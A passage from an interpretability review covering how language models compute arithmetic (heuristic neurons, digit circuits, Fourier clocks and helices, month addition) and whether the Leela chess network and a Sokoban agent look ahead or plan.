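The model might get a sum wrong because too few rules apply to it, or because the rules that apply add too little to the right answer's logit. Nikankin and his co-authors compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. Those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer's logit, which supports the second.

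The difference was small and came from a small sample, but Du and colleagues' steering results suggest the same thing. Among 388 additions where Llama3-8B got the last digit wrong, strengthening the neurons for the right digit and suppressing those for the wrong one corrected 213. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Probes on its late layers identified the first digit of the correct sum with over 90 per cent accuracy, on a test set where half of the model's own answers were wrong. Sun and colleagues think the probes pick up partial, noisy information about the right answer that the model fails to use in its output.

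Nikankin and his co-authors also asked whether the rules had replaced some earlier method. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training, the earliest that met their standard for good arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each intermediate stage, an average of 79 per cent of the rules' total effect came from neurons that would keep their rule to the end. At every stage, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

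From this the researchers conclude that a separate mechanism based on an algorithm is "unlikely". But even after full training, Pythia-6.9B gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right. It gets 75 per cent of divisions right, but half of those have the answer 0. The absence of a general algorithm in such a model is weak evidence that Llama3-8B, which gets 97 per cent of additions right, also lacks one.

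### How much the labels explain

People chose the five types by looking at plots, and Nikankin and his co-authors acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the network. Their test for matching neurons to rules is also fairly loose. For example, one rule covers subtractions with results from 150 to 180, of which there are 4,216 in the tested range. To see whether a neuron follows this rule, the procedure takes the 4,216 subtractions on which the neuron contributes most to the right answer. The neuron matches if at least 60 per cent of these, or 2,530, have results from 150 to 180.

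The researchers set this threshold by estimating false matches by hand. They also had many labels to try, with 83 versions of the remainder rules for the result and another 83 for an operand. Because so many labels could match by chance, the 91 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the knockouts.

Later studies found that the share of labelled neurons depends heavily on the list of rules. Du and colleagues used the same threshold but tried only rules for single digits of the result, and 66 of their 320 neurons matched. A classifier that used all 320 could still identify each digit more than 90 per cent of the time. Much of the information therefore seems to be spread over neurons that match no simple rule by themselves.

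*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) used the longer list of rules to test three Llama models on sums written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. It kept only the neurons that were important in all three formats. In Llama3-8B, 594 of the 784 addition neurons and all 733 multiplication neurons received a label, but only 424 of the 768 division neurons did. About 54 per cent of the addition neurons had the same types of rule in every format, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the other operations, which is still far above chance. Nearly four-fifths of the addition labels for symbolic sums concerned the result, so most of these labels describe the outcome of a calculation without explaining how the neuron performs it.

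The same researchers took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. Copying at most 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. The shared neurons clearly carry the answer in every format, but the successful run had already computed that answer, so the experiment can't show whether the neurons used separate rules to compute it.

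Researchers can avoid relying on hand-picked categories by fixing the candidate explanations before looking inside a model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) derives both the shortcuts and the correct rule from the task of comparing two quantities. It then tests which best predicts the models' answers and their responses to interventions, and finds that the shortcuts do. Unlike a search for recognisable neurons, this test could have supported the correct rule over the bag of heuristics.

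### Digits, carries and longer sums

Nikankin and his co-authors caution that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently, because the column method depends on separate digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found signs of such a method even in models that read "347" as one token. They searched for MLP neurons whose activity depended on the units, tens or hundreds digits, then swapped the activity of one group at a time between two sums. For example, with 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, moving the units group's activity from the second sum to the first should change the first answer from 578 to 573.

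Llama3-8B's answer changed to exactly the predicted number in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The rates in Llama3-70B were about half as high. Together, these groups contained about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer, compared with 1.5 per cent for the earlier circuit.

Baeumel and her co-authors suggest that many of the rules are fragments of digit circuits. On this view, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 is a neuron for a 9 in the hundreds place, and they found one in the hundreds group. They also found a neuron for even results in the units group. They cite work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found one pathway for a sum's rough size and another for its last digit. But they inspected only a small selection of neurons, and a rule for results between 150 and 180 involves two digits. Even if the rules were sorted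 by digit, each group would still contain many rules rather than one procedure.

The column method also needs a carry, an intermediate state that plays a similar role to the board in Othello. Baeumel and colleagues' main experiments used only sums without carries. In a further test, they moved the units group from 347 + 415, which has a carry, into 347 + 231. The answer shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, rather than 582, so the model must handle carries somewhere else. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when models add several longer numbers, their activations cluster by the next output digit and, within each cluster, separate by the incoming carry. Errors are common in the zones between clusters.

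Models that write the answer to a long sum from left to right must account for a carry before they reach the column that produces it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that models rely on a rule that checks only the next column. For 445 + 257, the tens add up to 9, which leads to a carry only if the units produce one first, so checking the tens alone doesn't determine whether the answer starts with 6 or 7. With three numbers, the incoming carry can be 0, 1 or 2, so the outgoing carry is uncertain when the tens add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19. The paper found this limitation in every model it investigated, including models that read numbers one digit at a time.

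Multiplication has more of these long-range dependencies. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while a middle digit depends on many digits and on carries from the columns to its right. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues found that models quickly learn the first and last digits of a product but struggle with the middle ones. They conclude that models learn simple shortcuts first and more complex ones later, but never learn the algorithm.

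That failure may come from the training method. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a transformer trained with implicit chain-of-thought, a method that starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. This model learned the connections between distant digits that multi-digit multiplication requires, while the same kind of network did not learn them with standard training.

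## Do language models add by treating numbers as positions on circles?

The local rules found in language models don't explain how a neuron combines the two numbers being added. The leading proposal is that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Researchers first worked out this method in networks far smaller than a language model, trained only on clock arithmetic.

### Adding on a clock

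On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after division by 12. Each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles needs no separate rule for sums above 12 because a full turn returns to the same position.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it could then add the rest almost perfectly.

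The network stores a number a as pairs of values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Each k gives a different clock, on which adding one to a turns the hand through k/113 of a circle. The network uses five of the 56 possible clocks, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

It can't simply add the angles, because it holds only their cosines and sines. Two identities from school trigonometry get round this:

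cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Everything on the right is a product of values that the network already has, and its attention and MLP layers compute the products approximately. The output layer then scores each possible answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One clock would in principle be enough to pick out that answer, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. On the network's five clocks, the same wrong answer scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If the clocks count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the wrong one about −2.

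Interventions on the network also support this account. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85 per cent of the variation in activity. Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 neurons with these formulas, and accuracy didn't change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's errors much worse. Deleting everything except the five reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent.

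Those neurons were parts of a procedure that can be written in three lines. Inspected one at a time, they would have looked like a bag of heuristics, with hundreds of striped patterns that each covered only some pairs of numbers.

### From memorising to generalising

The network memorised its training examples before it learned this procedure. For thousands of further rounds of training, it was perfect on those examples and poor on everything else. Then its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, a late jump called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

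Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the final network used, so they could look for them in earlier versions. At each stage of training, they removed these frequencies from the logits and measured how much worse the network did on the training examples. Removing them would have little effect on a network that relied on memorization.

| Training rounds | What happened inside | Accuracy on new pairs |
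|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised its examples, and the five frequencies played no part. | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The clocks formed, and the network came to depend on them for its training examples too. | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded from the weights. | Rose to nearly 100 per cent |

The jump therefore came well after the network had built most of the general method. The main cause seems to be weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the network's weights. Storing many separate answers takes more weight than the five clocks do, so shrinking favours the clocks. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never generalised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the half-trained network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and hypothesises that no third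 kind matters for the network's errors on this task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same late jump and the same trigonometry in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

This is the best-documented case of a network replacing many special cases with a compact method. However, the network was trained under unusual conditions, on a small set of examples repeated thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training data, accuracy on training pairs and unseen pairs rose together.

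### A second method for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that not all networks learn to add by adding angles, a method the paper calls the Clock. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. The Clock has to multiply values from one number by values from the other, which is easier with ordinary attention.

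Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only the one with ordinary attention used the Clock method. The other computed the midpoint of its two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 11 + 2 and 6 + 7 both make 1. The midpoint of 11 and 2 lies in the direction between 12 and 1, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, so both are on one line through the centre. Every pair that makes 1 has its midpoint on that line, and every other sum has its own line. To get the sum, the network only has to find which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in, which is why this method is called Pizza.

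The two methods score an answer c with nearly the same formula:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When that distance is zero, the Pizza method can't distinguish between sums. On the twelve-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints fall exactly on the centre. The formulas also help tell the two methods apart. In the network with constant attention, once the researchers had isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for 75 per cent.

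This network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. Each copy of the Pizza fails on some inputs, but numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another, so other copies can make up for those failures. A bag of heuristics works the same way, except that here every heuristic uses the same formula with a different value of w.

### A helix in language models

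Language models store numbers partly as waves, even though the ordinary numbers they add don't wrap round at 113 or 59. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) showed that these waves are important for addition in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on the task, and gave early evidence of them in larger models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned this into a full account of how a language model adds. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. (Pythia's score is far above the 30 per cent reported earlier because the numbers were smaller and the prompt included instructions.)

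Their proposal is that a model stores a number on a helix. A spiral staircase with ten steps to a turn gives the idea: numbers with the same last digit stand directly above one another, and height shows size. The models' version has four circles that share one line, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

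Here h(a) is the activity at the token for the number a, and C is a matrix that converts the nine values in the brackets into that activity. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even, the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 100 gives the last two digits.

To test the helix, the two researchers used activation patching on pairs of sums that differed only in the first number. They copied GPT-J's activity at that number's token from one sum into the other, and measured how far the logit of the first sum's answer rose. Copying the full activation gives a ceiling. They then copied only what the helix formula could reproduce, and compared it with two other summaries built from nine components. PCA (principal component analysis) picks the nine directions that capture the most variation, whatever their shape. A polynomial uses powers of a instead of waves. These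 are the results at the best layer for each method:

| Task | Full activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix retains 86 per cent of the full effect, more than PCA, even though PCA can take any shape. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix does not succeed merely because its formula is flexible enough to fit anything. For multiplication and division, the helix retains less of the effect than PCA, and for division it does no better than a polynomial, which has no periodic terms.

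Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80 per cent of the sums. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with a formula made of periodic and linear functions of a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly three-quarters of the accuracy it had with the real inputs.

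The helices for a and b go into layers 14 to 18 and a helix for a + b comes out, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, in which the neurons combine the two inputs. They suspect that the neurons use trigonometric identities, and say the Clock may be only one of several methods running in parallel. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect on the answer than in the other two models.

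### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B uses its addition machinery even on questions that contain no sum. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when the model is asked "What month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8 and computes 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert into February. Months lie on a circle inside the model, with December next to January, but the model doesn't find the answer by moving six places round that circle.

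The best evidence is that parts of the calculation are interchangeable. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. It tended to answer 14 when they copied activity from the question about August into an unrelated sum. This second kind of swap produced the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high (such as 114), and never produced the name of a month. The swaps gave different answers for 9 and 21, although both lead to September, so at this stage the model had not yet reduced the total to a month.

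The model sometimes adds correctly but then fails to convert the total into a month. For questions about months that it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying its internal activity into an addition problem still produced the right total (here, 30) in 63 per cent of cases.

Much of the adding happens in the MLP at layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, that write to the part of the activity holding the sum. The model uses almost the same neurons for plain addition as for adding with months, weekdays and hours. Switching off the 28 cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off every other neuron in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. The other layers were working normally in both tests, so the 28 neurons do not do the addition on their own. Most of the errors in the second test involved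 two large numbers, which suggests that the search missed some neurons with long periods.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to its own circle. A neuron's output works like an arrow on that circle, longer when the neuron is more active. The arrows in a group add up to one that points at the remainder when the answer is divided by the group's period.

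### 18 + 4 on four circles

"Four hours after 18:00" shows how the circles work together. Each one needs only the remainders of the two numbers:

| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Total | Remainder of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 2 |

Each circle then favours the numbers that have its remainder and, to a lesser degree, those close by. If a circle gives a possible answer the cosine of its angle from the right position, and all four count equally, the scores are as follows:

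| Period | 22 | 23 | 24 | 32 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1.07 | 1.31 | 2 | 4 |

Only 42 ties with 22, and the circles of period 50 and 100 would break the tie. The short periods help protect the answer from noise, even though any number with remainder 2 on the circle of 20 also has the right remainder on the other three. The circle of 20 puts 22 ahead of 23 by just 0.05, which a little noise could reverse, but the circle of 2 puts it ahead by 2.

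Two neurons handle the circle of 2. One fires when an even and an odd number add to an odd total, and the other fires when two even numbers add to an even total. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two neurons, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as expected from the table.

Llama's neurons may also help explain the step that remained hidden in GPT-J. Each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, and the trigonometric identities also consist of products. For questions about times and dates, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from each number. In neuron 8887, for instance, one value responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. Their product is therefore large for six hours after 15:00. In plain sums, however, both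 values in every neuron depend on both numbers, and nobody has yet shown that the sum of the products implements the identities.

### A rough size and a last digit

Researchers at Anthropic gave a different account in 2025, when they traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They studied features rather than single neurons. Features are patterns of activity that occur rarely and tend to have a recognisable meaning. The features formed two paths. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 led to one for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for that pair of digits, which represents a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

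The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, but it also fires outside explicit sums. For example, it fires in a list of academic references where the volume number ends in 6 and the journal's founding year implies a 9, so the publication year must end in 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

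The two paths resemble a helix with its short and long periods separated, and the Anthropic team itself compared them to Kantamneni and Tegmark's account. But the team described the parts as heuristics, because hardly any feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. Some important features also don't fit the helix. For example, a feature for sums that begin with 95, such as 950 to 959, is active over only one range of numbers and does not repeat.

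### When a wave is only a wave

Finding periodic structure in a network does not show that the network can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined different kinds of language model and found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the initial vectors that every model assigns to numbers. They found the same periods in a count of how often each number occurs in ordinary text, which involves no model.

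They then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored about 0 after training on the same text, even though its vectors had stronger waves of period 10 than the transformer's. In the LSTM, numbers ending in 2 have a different average position from numbers ending in 3, and this difference is enough to produce a wave. But the numbers in each group are so spread out that the groups overlap.

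The training text also matters. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared. The transformer still developed waves, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Usable circles seem to form only when numbers appear next to related words and other numbers.

This weakens any argument for a Clock that rests only on a picture of waves. It is less of a problem for the studies described above, in which changing or removing the waves changed the answers. It also helps to explain why Llama handles months with periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. In the transformer, remainders on division by 3, 7 or 9 were almost unreadable. When Fu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on sums written in base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15, so the circles appear to depend on the base in which the numbers are written.

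Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and miss structure because they have the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that multiplication modulo a prime has a tidy solution like the Clock. Earlier studies had suggested otherwise, because they found that networks trained on this task used all frequencies rather than a small set.

Relabeling the numbers as powers turns multiplication into addition on a clock. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm.

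Nguyen trained a small transformer to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it with the numbers in both orders:

| | Usual order | Ordered by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The same neurons' activity first looked like noise and then looked nearly perfectly ordered, although the network had not changed. Nguyen's evidence covers the shape of the activity but not the effects of altering it, so it is less complete than the evidence for modular addition. Still, a researcher looking for rules in the usual order would have needed an enormous number of them.

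### Separate rules or parts of one computation?

A neuron that fires for sums ending in 2 could belong to either account. Anything that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of waves, and this rule has an exact formula. With m = n − 2,

r(n) = (1/10) × [1 + 2cos(2πm/10) + 2cos(4πm/10) + 2cos(6πm/10) + 2cos(8πm/10) + cos(πm)]

equals 1 when n ends in 2 and 0 for every other whole number. "Ends in 2" and "a mixture of waves with periods that divide into 10" are the same statement.

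The accounts predict different shapes for the neuron's activity. Under a strict last-digit rule, the neuron would be inactive at 21 and 23. If its activity followed a single wave of period 10 that peaks at 22, it would still have 81 per cent of its peak strength at both numbers and would be at its lowest at 27. Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons only by where they contribute most, so their test could give both shapes the same label. Their labels are therefore compatible with an underlying Fourier computation.

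Groups of neurons are more informative than single ones. Independent rules could take any form as long as their combined output favors the right answer, but in a Fourier computation, the neurons for a given period have to add up to a vector that points to the correct position on the circle for every sum. The 28 neurons in Llama fit that description, which would be a strange coincidence if they were unrelated rules. The circles also explain why the same few periods keep recurring, while a list of rules does not.

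Local rules explain addition better than circles do where the pattern doesn't repeat. A neuron for results between 150 and 180, or a feature for sums that begin with 95, doesn't fit naturally on a circle of period 10 or 100. The helix also includes a straight line for size, and a network could pick out a range on it by subtracting one threshold from another, but that would itself be a local rule. Most plausibly, language models represent numbers and their sums in a shared form, with circles for the final digits, and neurons each contribute part of the sum's representation. Each contribution looks like a heuristic when examined alone. The contributions follow a common scheme for the last digit, but there is much weaker evidence of one for the sum's rough size.

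Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures of compact mechanisms and cruder heuristics to be normal in one model. But neither account of addition has yet shown how the neurons combine the two numbers.

There is much less evidence for circles outside addition and subtraction. The helix does worse than PCA on multiplying by 1.5 and on dividing by 5, so the models must be using some property of numbers that the helix leaves out. Lists of rules do better on multiplication, but they leave nearly half of the important division neurons in Llama3-8B unlabelled. These operations could still have a compact solution, as multiplication modulo a prime does with the discrete logarithm. That solution works because the powers of one number run through all the others before repeating. Ordinary products such as 26 × 21 = 546 don't wrap round in this way, and neither group of studies has found an equivalent relabelling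 for them in a language model.

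## Do game-playing networks look ahead or recognise patterns?

The legality of an Othello move depends only on the current board, but how good a chess move is depends on how the opponent can reply. Chess programs usually account for these replies with tree search, which tries a move on a copy of the board, then the replies, then the answers to those replies, and compares the resulting positions. In programs such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, while hand-written code runs the search.

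The network can also play without the search. It processes the board once and gives each legal move a probability, and the program plays the most probable one. Leela's network plays far better than most amateurs this way. It might recognise patterns on the present board, such as a knight attacking two valuable pieces, which is often well placed. Or it might look ahead, computing future moves within its layers before it outputs the probabilities. This look-ahead needs no outside program and can follow a single line of play, whereas search compares several.

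### A knight sacrifice on g6

The main example in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) is a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The same idea works in a simpler position. White has a king on g1, a rook on d4, a bishop on c4 and a knight on e5. Black has a king on h8, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7.

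The knight moves to g6 with check, and Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn. That opens the h-file in front of the black king, so the rook moves to h4 and gives mate. The king cannot escape because the bishop covers g8, the rook covers h7, and Black's own pawn is on g7.

Now add a white pawn on g4. The first two moves are still possible, but the rook can no longer reach h4, so White has simply lost a knight. A network that looks ahead should stop choosing the sacrifice. A network that only favours knight checks near a cornered king should still choose it. But a longer list of rules could include one about the rook's path, so the choice of move doesn't settle the question. The accounts differ more clearly on what happens inside the network, especially at h4, which is empty on both boards:

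| Change | Rules about the present board | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Add the pawn on g4 | The sacrifice loses support only if a rule checks the rook's path. | The sacrifice loses support because the mate is gone. |
| Keep the original board, but overwrite the activity on h4 with activity from the edited board | Little changes. | The sacrifice loses support if the network stores the rook's future move on h4. |
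| Stop g6 from reading information from h4 | Little changes. | The sacrifice loses support, because the future move can't influence the present one. |

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues tested predictions like these on a version of Leela's network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine or change its activity for one square at a time.

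The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning first move, and looked for positions that simple rules would get wrong. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50 per cent, or in which the opponent's reply was hard to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

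For each puzzle, the researchers generated boards with one small change, such as an extra pawn, and chose one where the change ruined the winning move according to Leela but made little difference to the small network. This steered the test away from rules simple enough for the small network to have learned. They then used activation patching to replace the activity on one square with activity from the changed board.

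Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move to h4 is the third. Overwriting the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. (Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.) The changed square and the first move's target also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, overwriting the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

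The information also has to get from the third move's target square to the first move's. One of the network's 360 attention heads, L12H12, seemed especially important for this. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. The researchers set to zero only the weight that lets the first move's target square receive information from the third move's. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the right move by over 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Most puzzles depended less on this one connection, so L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism.

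Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In 60 per cent of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is hard to explain with rules about the current board, because the piece has not yet reached that square.

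Finally, a probe given the first move's target identified the third move's target with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe alone could not account for most of the correct answers.

These experiments show that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does. The puzzles were unusually hard, and Leela had solved all of them. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because the solver had sacrificed a piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles. Leela also had an unusual opportunity to learn look-ahead, since its training data came from an earlier network playing with tree search.

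### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Overwriting the fifth move's target affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe found the seventh move's target more often than in an untrained network, but with low accuracy. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

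Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. L12H12 was most important when a piece moved to a square, the opponent captured it there, and the next move went elsewhere. The head responded to this sequence both at the start of a line and later, so Leela reuses part of its mechanism at different depths. But L12H12 mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, seemed to matter more in other lines. Leela's look-ahead may therefore consist partly of specialised rules, like the local rules that build and read Othello-GPT's board.

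To see whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally. Overwriting the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. Comparing the lines would produce this effect, but a separate comparison step isn't required, because move probabilities must add up to 1 and making one move less likely automatically makes the others more likely.

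Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A large pattern detector could also work in stages and store an intermediate result on the third move's square. One useful test would be to change the rules of chess slightly and see whether the mechanism still works. Cruz leaves this to future research.

### Correct moves that Leela abandons

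A network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted Leela's activity after each layer into move probabilities, as if the later layers added nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle or late layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that met nearly the same selection criteria.

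The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the puzzles that Leela got wrong. The look-ahead was still working, since the third move's square was again unusually important and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. But 87.3 per cent of the failed puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent Leela's final choice was a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture.

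Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They adjusted the activity in layer 13 to make Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, Leela gained 519 solutions and lost 129 with the best setting.

This supports their explanation, but the adjustment did more than recover answers that Leela had already found. With it, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so some of the improvement may have come from making Leela more aggressive. Even so, the study shows why a tactical mistake is weak evidence that a network can't look ahead.

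### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied a network trained on Sokoban by trial and error, with rewards for progress but no built-in planner or model of the game. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one step to the next. At each step, it runs its three layers three times before choosing a move.

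Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the network's activity at each square to predict the direction in which a box would next leave the square and the direction from which the player would next enter it. The predictions, drawn on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network first laid out a direct but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one.

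To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point the player or box towards the long route. They counted a trial as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. These are the results for edits to the last layer:

| What the edit redirected | Probe's directions | Random directions of similar size |
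|---|---|---|
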